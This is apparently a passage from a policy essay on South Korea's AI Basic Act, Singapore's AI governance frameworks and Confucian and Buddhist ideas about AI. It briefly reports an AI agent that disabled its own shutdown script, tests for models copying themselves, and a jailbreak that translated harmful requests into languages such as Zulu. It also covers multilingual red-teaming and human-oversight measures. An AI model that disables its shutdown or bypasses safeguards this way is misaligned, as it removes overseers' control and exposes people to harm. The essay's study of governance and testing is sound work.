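Korean officials began with soft law, issuing national ethics standards for AI through the Ministry of Science and ICT in December 2020. The standards have three principles: human dignity, the public good of society, and the fitness of technology for its purpose. They also set ten requirements, on human rights, privacy, diversity, prevention of harm, public benefit, solidarity, data management, accountability, safety and transparency.

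Of these terms, "public good" is the most likely to have a Confucian meaning. The Korean word, *gonggongseon*, starts with *gong*, the character for what is public and impartial, which Confucians contrast with private interest. The *Book of Rites* uses the same character to describe an age of great unity when everything under heaven belonged to all. But Korean writers mainly use the full compound for the Western idea of the common good. The ministry explains it as society seeking the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible, which is closer to Jeremy Bentham than to the *Rites*, and does not mention roles, ritual or the ruler's example. Replacing "public good" with "general welfare" would not change any of the requirements.

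Of the principles in the standards, solidarity is the closest to harmony, because it concerns relations between groups and care for future generations. It also appears in the Montreal Declaration, a Canadian set of AI principles from 2018, and the Korean drafters studied foreign lists of principles before writing their own.

Two explanatory notes matter more for AI safety. In the first, the drafters call AI a means for human beings but deny any "human species-centrism", a phrase Song could quote to support her view that East Asian thinkers do not put people above the rest of nature. In the second, they exclude AI that is sentient, self-aware or a person, which is the kind of AI Zeng wrote his symbiosis principles for. The safety requirement says developers should try to give users a way to control a system that makes obvious errors or causes harm, which engineers in any country might have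 asked for.

The guidance soon proved too weak. Within weeks, a Korean start-up had to withdraw its chatbot iLuda over abusive language. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a review for the Stimson Center, Lee (2026) counts the iLuda case among the harms that the later law addresses, along with sexual deepfakes on Telegram in 2024. The data-protection regulator fined iLuda's maker about 103 million won in 2021, but had to do so under the privacy law because the ethics standards carry no fines.

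### What the Act requires

Legislators introduced a comprehensive AI bill in 2021. According to *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), there were about twenty competing bills by late 2024, which a subcommittee merged. The National Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its purpose is to protect human rights and dignity and improve the quality of life while "strengthening national competitiveness", in the translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

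The strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights. The Act names ten areas: energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric data in criminal investigations, decisions about individuals such as hiring and lending, transport, public services, and the assessment of pupils. The government can add others by decree.

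Suppose a bank buys a model that scores loan applicants and offers the service to its customers. It would have to do roughly the following:

1. Check in advance whether the system is high-impact. If in doubt, it can ask the ministry, which normally has 30 days to answer.
2. Tell users beforehand that the service relies on AI.
3. Manage the risks, protect users, explain the main grounds for a result as far as is technically possible, and keep records for five years.
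4. Put a human being in charge of oversight, and publish that person's name and contact details.
5. "Endeavour" to assess the effects on fundamental rights. This step is voluntary, but public bodies must give priority to products that have had such an assessment.

The act's transparency rules also require companies to label what generative AI produces, and to do so clearly when people could mistake it for reality.

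Developers of the largest models have separate safety duties. According to the US Commercial Service's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the decree's criteria for these models are more than 10²⁶ operations in training, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad effect on fundamental rights. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach the training threshold. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry.

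### Where the provisions came from

Most of these provisions closely resemble ones in foreign laws. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the law as following the EU's AI Act and a similar law in Colorado.

| | South Korea | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | "High-impact" AI in ten named areas | "High-risk" AI, on a largely overlapping list | Colorado's 2024 act: "high-risk" AI in decisions on jobs, loans, housing and the like |
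| Banned uses | None | Several, including social scoring | None in Colorado's act |
| Threshold for the largest models | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶, in a revoked presidential order and in California's 2025 law |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $21,000) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation in California's law |

Some of the borrowing is visible in the wording. The Korean definition of an AI system includes "various levels of autonomy and adaptability", where the OECD's definition, which the EU largely adopted, has "autonomy and adaptiveness". When a deepfake is part of an artwork, Korean companies may label it in a way that does not spoil the work's exhibition or enjoyment. In the same case, the EU requires disclosure that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work".

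In *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a November press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) justifies the computing threshold of 10²⁶ by "international regulatory trends", naming the American, Californian and EU figures. The American figure came from an order by President Biden that President Trump had revoked on 20 January 2025, a day before South Korea promulgated its Act. The ministry still chose the American figure over the EU's, which is ten times lower and would cover more models. The choice also suited South Korean firms such as Naver and Kakao, which build large models of their own.

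A smaller part of the Act is home-grown. FPF regards its use of public procurement to reward impact assessments as fairly novel. The Act's form also comes from a modern bureaucratic tradition that is, in a sense, East Asian. Legislators in both Japan and South Korea often pass a "basic act" that creates a committee, requires a national plan and leaves details to ministries.

Korean legislators sometimes write Confucian virtues into statutes. The Character Education Promotion Act of 2015 lists propriety and filial piety first among the values that schools should cultivate, and a 2007 act promotes filial piety by name. In 2011 the Constitutional Court upheld a rule that barred people from filing criminal complaints against their own parents, a position similar to that of the son in the *Analects* who conceals his father's theft. Article 9 of the constitution directs the state to develop traditional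 culture, so the drafters of an AI law had a legal ground for mentioning it.

South Korea's legislators did not appeal to philosophical tradition in the AI Basic Act's purpose clause or in any of the amended article headings listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). Individual members may well have done so in debate. But in its account of the enforcement decree, the science ministry gives foreign thresholds, the growth of domestic industry and the avoidance of duplicate rules as its reasons. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, presented the decree as a cornerstone of the country's position as "one of the world's top three AI powers".

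### A binding law with few penalties

The law is binding, but its penalties are limited. FPF lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order from the ministry, failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative where a foreign company needs one. A developer that neglects its safety duties is therefore fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem. Even then, the maximum fine is less than a third of what the maker of iLuda paid under the privacy law.

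The ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations. Some companies wanted more relief, but Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves and promised instead to apply them flexibly. In the law's first year, South Korean companies have therefore had legal duties but little risk of punishment for breaking them, a position not very different from that of companies in Japan.

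The ministry says officials are leading with guidance and keeping punishment in reserve because companies need time to prepare. One could still call this preference for guidance Confucian, but it also has supporters with no stake in Confucian thought. Shim (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reports that Amazon's cloud business praised South Korea for putting guidance before penalties in the first year, and complained that differing national rules discourage investment.

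Most of the changes that took effect or passed during 2026 concern the supply and use of AI:

- On 21 July a revised decree came into force. It covers public procurement, support for start-ups, research institutes and help for "AI-vulnerable" groups, as MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) summarises it.
- In October an amendment passed that requires state-funded training data to go into a shared national repository, according to Lee Kyung-tae (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.
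- On 6 November the presidential committee on AI strategy decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones, but to seek separate legislation for defence and security, which the Act excludes (Kim Dong-won's *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (2026)).

Assembly members are interested in more than promoting AI. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (An, 2026) counts nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August, from both main parties and a smaller one. Some would loosen labelling rules or open up training data. Others would protect children, or treat AI that assigns and manages work as high-impact. Several respond to the risks of powerful models and agents.

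### Competitiveness and rights

Industry objects mainly to vagueness and cost. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, complained that the draft decree defined "AI business" too broadly and did not properly distinguish companies that build an AI system from those that use it in a service. In *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, praises the ambition of combining strategy, industrial policy and regulation in one statute but thinks the "blunt regulatory mandates" will weaken it. In a December 2025 survey that Lee cites, 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups said they were not ready to comply. The law was due to take effect a month later, so this was a fair reason for a grace period, but it does not show that the duties are too strict.

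Civil society groups think the law protects too little. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the Act bans no uses of AI. It asks how a job seeker could recognise bias in a recruitment system, and what would stop the police from watching citizens with cameras that track people and predict crime. Lee adds the case of the chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones. Under the Act, a victim could expect a label on the image and a small fine if the label was missing, but would need other laws for anything more.

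A gap in the Act's basic categories may be more serious. Its transparency duties are owed to users, but the people a system affects often aren't users. Kim Dong-won (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports an example from the lawyer Kang Ji-won. A bank that builds its own scoring model could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so it is neither a developer nor a user business under the Act. If that argument held, the bank would have no duty to tell applicants that it had used AI to assess them, and applicants who don't know this can hardly contest the result. Kang says only that the Act's wording invites this argument, not that the Act exempts such banks. The ministry's draft decree made the argument easier by exempting AI used solely for internal business from the transparency duties.

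This gap is relevant to the cultural claim. We would expect someone who believed that relationships constitute a person to start with everyone a decision affects, including both a loan applicant and the family that depends on the loan. The drafters started with a provider and its customer, as a commercial lawyer would. The groups that want the law to cover more people argue from individual rights, even about care of the old, where Song's Confucian scholars would speak of children's duties. APC's 2025 report on AI in Korea, by the Korean group Jinbonet, objects on privacy and consent grounds to a state project that monitors older people's health through connected devices.

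### What Korean philosophers argue

The relational self appears in Korean academic writing about AI, outside the legislature. Heisook Kim's essay on freedom appeared in the *Journal of Confucian Philosophy and Culture*, published by Sungkyunkwan University in Seoul, which traces its history to the royal Confucian academy of 1398. Kim begins her argument about surveillance by observing that digital networks are making everyone, including Westerners, more relational. She argues that the Western ideal of the free individual therefore needs rethinking, and that other traditions may help.

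The argument is weakest in its use of the word "relational". A Confucian role binds both sides, so a father has duties to his son, and each knows who the other is. A platform's owners know a great deal about a user who knows almost nothing about them, and they owe that user little beyond the terms of service, so the relationship is more like exposure than kinship. A Confucian could use this difference to argue well against surveillance, and Kim comes close to doing so when she warns of both "surveillance capitalism and surveillance socialism".

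Kim also differs from Zeng, who used the idea of the relational self to defend China's health codes. She discusses East Asian tracking systems alongside infringements of individual freedom, then raises the threat of a totalitarian society. Two philosophers can therefore share a view of the person but disagree about what the state may do to people, which makes that view a poor predictor of policy.

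To address biased technology, she proposes "transversal rationality", a process of bringing together criticisms from different cultures and continually revising the result. She defines transversality as uniting diverse elements without erasing their differences. This is almost exactly the harmony described in *Analects* 13.23, but she takes the idea from Jean-Paul Sartre and Félix Guattari. The Fudan researchers similarly drew on a European thinker, Sloterdijk, for the relational self, although a Confucian source was available.

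None of this can have shaped the Act, because Kim gave the paper as an address in the United Arab Emirates in February 2025, a month after the Act was promulgated. The journal published it that August, shortly before the ministry released its first draft of the decree, but the ministry's published reasons contain nothing similar.

Buddhist ideas about controlling machines have reached a Korean audience through fiction. In Park Seong-hwan's story "Readymade Bodhisattva", which Kim Jee-woon filmed for *Doomsday Book* (2012), a robot at a temple appears to attain enlightenment. The monks revere it, but its manufacturer sees a dangerous malfunction and wants to destroy it. In the film, the robot resolves the dispute by ending its own existence. Korean regulators have avoided the question this story raises of whether a machine's standing could ever limit its owner's right to switch it off. The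 2020 standards do not cover such a machine, and the Act treats AI throughout as something that businesses make and provide.

### The five questions applied

The Act does not name a philosophical tradition or use a term exclusive to one. In February, the National AI Strategy Committee and the science ministry published the national AI plan for 2026–2028, which includes culture only as one of twelve fields to strengthen, under the heading of an AI-based "cultural power". The plan also uses the phrase "AI basic society", which echoes President Lee Jae-myung's long-standing campaign for a basic income and can be explained without Confucianism.

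South Korea's Act defines human control more clearly than Japan's does. Under the Japanese Act, the company in Tokyo whose agent disabled its own shutdown script would have no duty to report the incident. If the company were in Seoul and its model were above the threshold, it would need a system for responding to such incidents and would have to send the ministry the results of its risk work. Officials could inspect its premises and order it to correct a violation. Control belongs first to the company and then to the ministry. People affected by a high-impact system can find the name of its human supervisor on a website, but they have no power to stop the system.

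The Act sets no general limit on machine autonomy. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, said at the same seminar as Kang that if people check an agent's work only at the end, the damage may already have happened, but if they must approve every step, there is little point in having an agent. He would require prior approval for some tasks and let agents handle others alone. A bill from June would take a first step by making businesses set the limits of an agent's authority in advance, but Jeong wants an assessment of the economic and social effects before any new rule.

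The Act addresses catastrophic risk only indirectly. NYCU, a Taiwanese university with a digital law centre, likens the scope of the safety article to SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 named critical harms, such as mass casualties from biological weapons, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The Korean article requires risk management but doesn't mention critical harms or a shutdown capability. South Korea had also hosted the 2024 summit at which AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the Act contains none. American debates may be changing this. Yoon (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, links renewed attention to the Act with calls in the United States to slow development. One of the summer's bills would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public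 safety. *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026), in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, lists "response to superintelligence" as a keyword, which suggests that the subject has come up but is thin evidence of a policy.

Factors other than philosophical tradition can explain nearly all of these provisions. Imported legal models explain the categories and much of the wording, and industrial ambition explains the low fines and the high threshold. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), writing for a Korean social policy institute, describes the law as a mix of European-style rights protection and American-style promotion of AI, with somewhat more weight on promotion.

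The provision on AI-vulnerable groups is probably the best candidate for Confucian influence. The Confucian philosopher Mencius praised King Wen for putting widows, widowers, orphans and the childless old first in his government. The 2026 amendment guarantees people who have difficulty using AI a say in policy. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, includes among them women whose careers have been interrupted, job seekers, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the capital region. But the reason it gives is that such people may be unable to afford the best AI services and so fall behind. That would be reason enough for a welfare state to help them, Confucian or not, and a government that wants everybody to use AI has a further reason to do so.

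## Singapore's governance frameworks and its official Shared Values

South Korea's legislators had constitutional grounds for mentioning tradition in their AI law but left it out. Singapore is a better place to look for a link between tradition and AI policy, because its parliament has adopted a list of communitarian values and its schools teach them. An official who wanted to base AI policy on local values could use that list without first having to interpret a classical text.

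### The white paper of 1991

In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, then first deputy prime minister, warned his party's youth wing that Western influence was making Singaporeans more individualist. According to the National Library Board (2004), he feared that this would weaken social cohesion and competitiveness, and so threaten economic growth and the country's survival. The case for official values was therefore partly economic from the start. In the first years after independence in 1965, ministers had talked mostly about survival and pragmatism and had rarely mentioned Confucius.

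A committee under Lee Hsien Loong, then trade minister and later prime minister, consulted ethnic and religious groups. The result was the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Shared Values* (1991). Parliament debated it for two days, reworded two of the five values and adopted them all on 15 January 1991. They ask Singaporeans to:

1. Put the nation before any one community, and "society above self".
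2. Treat the family as society's basic unit.
3. Give individuals the community's support and respect.
4. Settle differences by consensus, not conflict.
5. Keep harmony between races and between religions.

Both changes gave the individual a little more room. Some members thought the draft put the nation too far ahead of the person, so parliament added "respect" to the third value. The fourth value had read "Consensus instead of contention", but this was changed after members objected that it could mean suppressing debate. The official Chinese version of the fourth value, in the Language Councils' *Five Shared Values*, begins with *qiutong cunyi*, "seek common ground while keeping differences", a phrase associated with the diplomacy of Zhou Enlai, Mao's premier. It leaves more room for differences than the English does, which brings it closer to harmony as the *Analects* describes it.

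Malay and Indian Singaporeans had reason to suspect that the list favoured Confucianism, because in the 1980s the government had brought in foreign scholars to help design a school course in Confucian ethics. Hinduism Today's *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (1989) reported that Lee denied the new ideology was Confucianism by another name and said its values were compatible with all the major local cultures. The white paper gives a similar assurance. But it also recommends the Confucian idea of government by *junzi*, honourable people whom the public trusts, as better suited to Singapore than the Western habit of limiting governments and treating them with suspicion.

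That passage matters for AI safety because independent testing of developers and ministries depends on the habit of suspicion. Zeng Yi proposes the *junzi* as a model for superintelligence. People who trust a *junzi* will see less need for inspection, but they have no easy way to tell beforehand whether a minister or a machine is one.

The education scholar Charlene Tan (2012) criticises the Shared Values white paper for presenting individual rights and interests as conflicting with the nation's. On what she calls a dominant Confucian view, all human beings have rights based on their dignity, worth and equality. So even if the Shared Values were essentially Confucian, they would reflect one disputed version of Confucianism.

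### The argument over Asian values

In the 1990s Singaporean leaders made a similar case abroad. Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister, and Mahathir Mohamad of Malaysia were the best-known defenders of "Asian values". They argued that East Asia had grown rich because of its culture. *Confucianism and Nation Building in Singapore* lists the qualities that many observers credited, among them respect for authority, preference for order, thrift and emphasis on education. Lee and Mahathir also argued that a society with such values could reasonably put order and prosperity ahead of some civil liberties, even if Western governments disagreed.

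The second claim is more plausible in a modest form. Carnegie Council's *The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights* (1996) separates "thin" rights, such as freedom from slavery and arbitrary killing, from "thick" rights, which lack universal agreement. Governments accused of violating thin rights usually deny the facts rather than defend themselves on cultural grounds. Cultures often differ over thick rights mainly in what they prioritize.

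The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He argued that:

- Asia has most of the world's population, and no set of values unites its people and sets them apart from everyone else.
- Asian traditions include defenders of tolerance, such as the Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar, just as Western ones include authoritarians such as Plato. Confucius himself told a disciple to tell his prince the truth even if it gave offence.
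- Comparisons between countries show no general link between authoritarian rule and growth. East Asia's success owed much to schooling, land reform and open markets, which a democracy can also have.

A few tolerant emperors do not show what most Asians believed, but neither do the few quotations about obedience that defenders of Asian values cite. The claim that Confucianism caused economic growth is also weak, because scholars who followed the sociologist Max Weber had long used Confucianism to explain why China *failed* to develop capitalism. If it can be used to explain both stagnation and growth, it doesn't explain either very well. Asians also argued on both sides of the debate. In 1994 Kim Dae-jung, the dissident who later became South Korea's president, answered Lee Kuan Yew partly by citing Mencius, who thought that people could remove a bad ruler.

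If the distinction between thin and thick rights holds, Singapore's culture should show in its AI rules on offensive content and personal data, but hardly at all in its approach to catastrophic risk. Privacy and freedom of speech are thick rights, while the right not to be killed by a machine that nobody can stop is about as thin as a right can be.

### The model frameworks

Singapore's main guidance on AI is a series of voluntary frameworks for companies. The Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and the second edition (2020) at the next Davos meeting. In May 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), of which the PDPC is part, and its AI Verify Foundation issued a framework for generative AI. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers AI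 agents.

| | 2019 and 2020 | Generative AI, 2024 | Agentic AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | Companies choose one of three levels | Developers and deployers share responsibility | People approve actions at checkpoints, and companies audit the approvers |
| Machine autonomy | Full automation where harm is slight | No scale of levels | Limits on each agent's tools, permissions and freedom to plan |
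| Severe risk | Catastrophic failure through cyberattack is out of scope | Alignment research; tests for dangerous abilities | Errors that spread; agents that collude or behave unpredictably together |
| Local values | Companies consider the norms of each market | Training data that reflect local languages and cultures | Users may set their own limits |
| Benchmarks | OECD, European Commission, engineering bodies | Foreign safety institutes and standards bodies | International AI Safety Report, World Economic Forum, company guides |

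In the 2019 edition, the PDPC declined to write another set of ethical principles. It saw a consistent core in the existing ones, with "a penumbra of variation across cultures, jurisdictions and industry sectors". The 2020 edition has an annex of twelve principles from existing lists, including those of the OECD, the European Commission and an American software association. The twelve include alignment with human rights but not harmony.

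Under the first two editions of the PDPC's Model AI Governance Framework, a company weighs its commercial aims against the risks, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from a wrong decision, and chooses a level of human oversight. Two of the levels, human in the loop and human over the loop, roughly match the "in" and "on" arrangements in Japan's 2026 plan. The framework also allows a third, human out of the loop, in which nobody can override the system, as when a shop's software recommends products.

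The ride-hailing company Grab chose to keep humans out of the loop when matching drivers with passengers because it makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, far too many for people to review, and a poor match rarely endangers anyone. Chinese ride-hailing companies can hardly check every match by hand either, although Xi Jinping's demand that AI stay "always under human control" sounds much stricter. The PDPC is more open than Xi about this practical limit on human oversight.

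Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework gives less guidance on rare disasters. Its chart of probability and severity has a box for severe but unlikely harms, which would include most catastrophic risks, but it has no rule for how much oversight they need. For safety-critical systems, the 2019 edition said companies "should ensure" that a person can take control, or can shut the system down safely where control is impossible. The 2020 edition softened this, saying that it "would be prudent" to do so.

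In both editions, companies first consider the effect on the individual, rather than harm to society as the first Shared Value would suggest. The PDPC adds that some risks appear only in groups, as when many investors follow the same algorithm's tips and make the market unstable. A company's values "could reflect the societal norms of the territories" where it operates, so a multinational would adjust to the culture of each market. For example, one country may accept gaming advertisements while another does not.

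The 2024 framework puts less emphasis on approving individual decisions, because a general-purpose model has no single decision to approve. IMDA asks instead how developers, deployers and others should share responsibility. It also calls for alignment research and early tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself. This is the first of the frameworks to discuss something like loss of control, which it treats as a research topic.

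For agents, IMDA separates what a system can reach from how freely it can plan. An agent that reads customer records but cannot change them has a small "action-space". One that works out its own steps has a lot of autonomy. A company can restrict either. The Singapore software firm Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, sorts requests to its computer help desk this way:

- About 60% are harmless and fully reversible, such as password resets. The agent handles them alone, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks.
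- For about 30%, the agent finds the cause and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it.
- The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

IMDA admits that constant human oversight is impractical at scale and asks for approval at significant points, especially before irreversible actions. But people who approve hundreds of requests soon stop reading them. Companies should therefore track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond, since a very low override rate may mean that they are approving requests without checking them. IMDA's concern is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer. Treating agreement between human and machine as a warning sign is hard to derive from the fourth Shared Value, "Consensus, not conflict".

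It also recommends hard limits over instructions. Removing an agent's access to a tool works better than telling the agent not to use it, and a system should refuse new actions when it cannot reach a supervisor. Both measures would help with an agent that resists control, but IMDA is mainly concerned with ordinary business failures. Its five types of risk are erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased actions, data breaches, and disruption to connected systems.

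### Where harmony has practical effect

Singapore enforces harmony between its communities by law. Malays and Chinese fought in deadly riots in 1964. In a white paper on religious harmony, which the United Nations (1991) circulated, the government warned that if one group attacked other faiths or used religion for political ends, the others would mobilise in response, "if necessary militantly". Under a 1990 act, a minister can issue restraining orders against religious leaders who stir up hostility, and parliament created similar powers for race in 2025. China's principle of human-machine harmony is not backed by comparable laws.

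These laws apply to people rather than AI models, so someone who uses a chatbot to write and spread an attack on Muslims may break them, whatever the developer intended. The government has no general preference for soft law. It legislates when it sees a threat to social peace, as it did with these laws and with its 2024 ban on deepfakes of candidates during elections. A cultural preference for guidance therefore does not explain its voluntary approach to AI companies.

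Harmony has also influenced what Singapore tests AI models for. In late 2024 IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together more than 50 specialists from nine Asian countries to red-team four language models, deliberately trying to make them show cultural bias. Working in English and their own languages, the specialists often got a stereotyped answer from a single ordinary question. Tests written in California could easily miss insults that Singaporeans would recognise.

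Testing AI models in several languages is a matter of security as well as cultural sensitivity. In 2023, researchers at Brown University showed that they could get past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages such as Zulu. In 2025, Singapore led a joint exercise with other countries' AI safety institutes that tested two models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Cantonese. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. Anyone with a translation program can exploit these weaknesses, whatever language they speak.

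Since 2023, the state-backed programme AI Singapore has been building SEA-LION, a family of open models for South-East Asian languages. Later versions adapt American models such as Meta's Llama and, from 2025, also Alibaba's Qwen. Singaporean engineers can improve such a model's Tamil or Indonesian, but they start from another company's choices about data and safety.

This work is the best evidence that a local value has affected AI safety in Singapore, because it changes what testers count as a failure. That value, however, is multiracialism, which the state developed after the riots to stop any one community's tradition from dominating. The work also has a commercial purpose, since South-East Asia has nearly 700 million people and foreign models handle many of its languages poorly. No general rule keeps a model that fails these tests off the market.

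### Cultural difference as an excuse

In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020), Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argues that people can use appeals to local culture to evade the ethics of AI. They can say that the culture lacks a value, for example that local people do not care about privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, for example that local people welcome state intervention. Outsiders who respect cultural differences may find either claim difficult to answer.

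Human rights are supposed to prevent such evasions, because they apply everywhere. But Wong thinks that advocates of governing AI through human rights have neglected culture, which leaves their approach philosophically incomplete and harder to apply outside the West. He concludes that the approach needs cultural values too. His later chapter, *Global Governance of AI, Cultural Values, and Human Rights*, returns to the complaint that supposedly universal rights have failed to accommodate these values.

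A Singaporean case shows why claims about what a culture values need checking. In January 2021 the government disclosed that police could use data from TraceTogether, its COVID-19 contact-tracing system, in criminal investigations, although ministers had earlier said the data would be used only to trace infections. An official could have defended this by quoting "society above self" from the Shared Values, but there was a public outcry, and within weeks parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Singaporeans evidently cared about privacy, or at least about the government keeping its word.

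People can share a norm without sharing the reasons for it, which is a good answer to Wong's worry and one his own conclusion partly anticipates. The philosopher Charles Taylor made this case about human rights in the 1990s. One example is a rule that someone on a hospital ward must be able to halt an AI system. A liberal may support it because patients have rights, a Confucian because doctors have duties to those in their care, and a Buddhist because it prevents suffering. If so, cultural difference is no excuse for ignoring the rule. Tan's Confucian defence of rights similarly gives Confucian reasons to protect privacy.

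The agreement may break down when the rule needs interpreting. If the patient wants the system switched off and her family wants it left on, the liberal will probably side with the patient, while some Confucians would want the family to decide. People with different reasons can therefore agree more reliably on a specific rule, such as who on the ward holds the switch, than on a broad principle such as "human control". Shared reasons also cannot bind a government that never wanted the rule and is using culture as an excuse, so courts, voters or trading partners have to hold it to the rule.

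### The trading hub

Trade explains most of the frameworks better than the Shared Values do. Celine Yang's *Transnational AI Ethics and Singapore’s Position in International Ethical Fragmentation* quotes Singapore's 2023 national AI strategy, which treats partnership on AI innovation and governance as important to its position as a "trusted hub". A hub benefits if an American bank, a Chinese payments company and a local start-up can all follow its guidance, so it has a reason to keep its own values out of the text. Yang advises Singapore to build on words that both Chinese and American documents use, such as "bias" and "misuse", and to avoid moral judgements that would alienate either side.

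The agentic framework fits this description well. IMDA launched it at Davos, where the PDPC had launched its predecessors, and revised it after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its case studies include Tencent and Google. The government also wants companies to use AI agents. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* describes a planned 400% tax deduction on up to S$50,000 of AI spending a year. Singapore's wish to be useful to all sides also helps explain the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 agreement among experts on priorities for safety research.

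Regulators in London and Washington also consult companies, so this consultation may not reflect the shared value of "consensus, not conflict". In 1991, parliament had in mind a broader consensus than one among banks and software firms.

Singapore adopts its partners' standards selectively. It has taken the vocabulary they share and left out the obligations they disagree about. For example, it has not copied the European Union's binding AI law, which carries large fines, even though the EU is a major partner. This approach keeps costs low for business and offends nobody, but it leaves the frameworks weakest on the issues where the major powers disagree most.

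### The five questions

1. *Does a tradition appear?* The guiding principles of 2019 and 2020 are that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI should be "human-centric". None of these terms belongs to an Asian tradition in particular. Even the Shared Values name no tradition. In 2012 Lawrence Wong, now prime minister, told parliament that they drew on "common threads in our varied cultural heritage", according to MCCY's *The relevance of our shared values*, a page from the culture ministry.
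2. *Whose control is it?* Control belongs to the company that deploys the system. A person whom an automated decision harms may be able to ask for a review, if the company has chosen to offer one.
3. *How much machine autonomy?* Singapore accepts full automation more openly than China does, and ties it to the harm that a mistake would cause.
4. *Is there a duty on catastrophic risk?* The frameworks are voluntary, so no legal duty follows even from the 2024 passage on dangerous abilities. A developer in Singapore that found its model copying itself would have less to report to the state than one in Seoul above the computing threshold.
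5. *Would a rival explanation do?* The needs of a hub predict nearly everything except the attention to insults between local communities. For that, the fifth Shared Value is a real part of the explanation, together with the memory of 1964.

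## Confucian and Buddhist proposals for how AI should behave

Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed Confucian or Buddhist values for machines, unlike Singapore's Shared Values, which parliament wrote for citizens. These scholars come closer than any of the four governments to explaining what an AI system should do when someone gives it a bad order. Many of them work outside the four countries. JeeLoo Liu, who drafted seven Confucian rules for robots, teaches in California, and Soraj Hongladarom, who writes on Buddhism and AI, teaches in Bangkok. Their proposals show what the traditions could contribute to AI safety, but they are poor evidence of what Chinese or Korean officials think.

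### Harmony and the fear of superintelligence

In 2020, researchers in Germany and Japan proposed adding harmony as a design principle to five that summarise many Western ethics codes: do good, avoid harm, respect personal autonomy, be just, and make systems explainable and hold someone accountable for them. A program could satisfy all five while telling a patient that her cancer is terminal, but most people would still want a human being to tell her. The researchers proposed harmony because such a program lacks tact. Designers would then have to ask which tasks a system should leave to people, when it should stay silent and what it should not record. For example, a camera that checks whether people keep their distance in an epidemic can detect faces without identifying whose they are.

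Tact and safety can conflict. An assistant that avoids giving offence may fail to warn a surgeon who is about to operate on the wrong knee. The researchers recognise this danger. They describe Japanese nurses who disagreed with doctors but kept quiet out of respect for rank, and they regard that silence as a failure of harmony. A designer would therefore need to know when a machine should speak up, but the researchers say tact depends on the situation and follows no universal rules. Much of their idea of tact also comes from German educational theory, so it is only partly East Asian.

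Bing Song applies the idea of harmony to nature as a whole. She thinks Chinese philosophers fear superintelligence less because their traditions don't rank humans first and already include beings more capable than humans. This may explain their calm, but it doesn't justify it, because people can have reason to fear something without feeling superior to it. Safety researchers worry that a more capable system might kill people or take away their control over decisions, which would be just as bad for people who had never thought themselves special. Refusing to rank humans first may even make the danger greater, since a Buddhist who counts every sentient being would include animals among the victims. Belief in more capable beings isn't unique to Eastern traditions either, since Christians have believed in such beings for two thousand years and have thought some of them hostile.

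The Chinese traditions give human beings a special place among creatures. In Song's own account, people stand between heaven and earth and have a unique ability to help both flourish. Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, called human beings the noblest creatures under heaven because they alone have a sense of what is right. In the *Analects*, when the stables burn down, Confucius asks whether anyone was hurt and does not ask about the horses.

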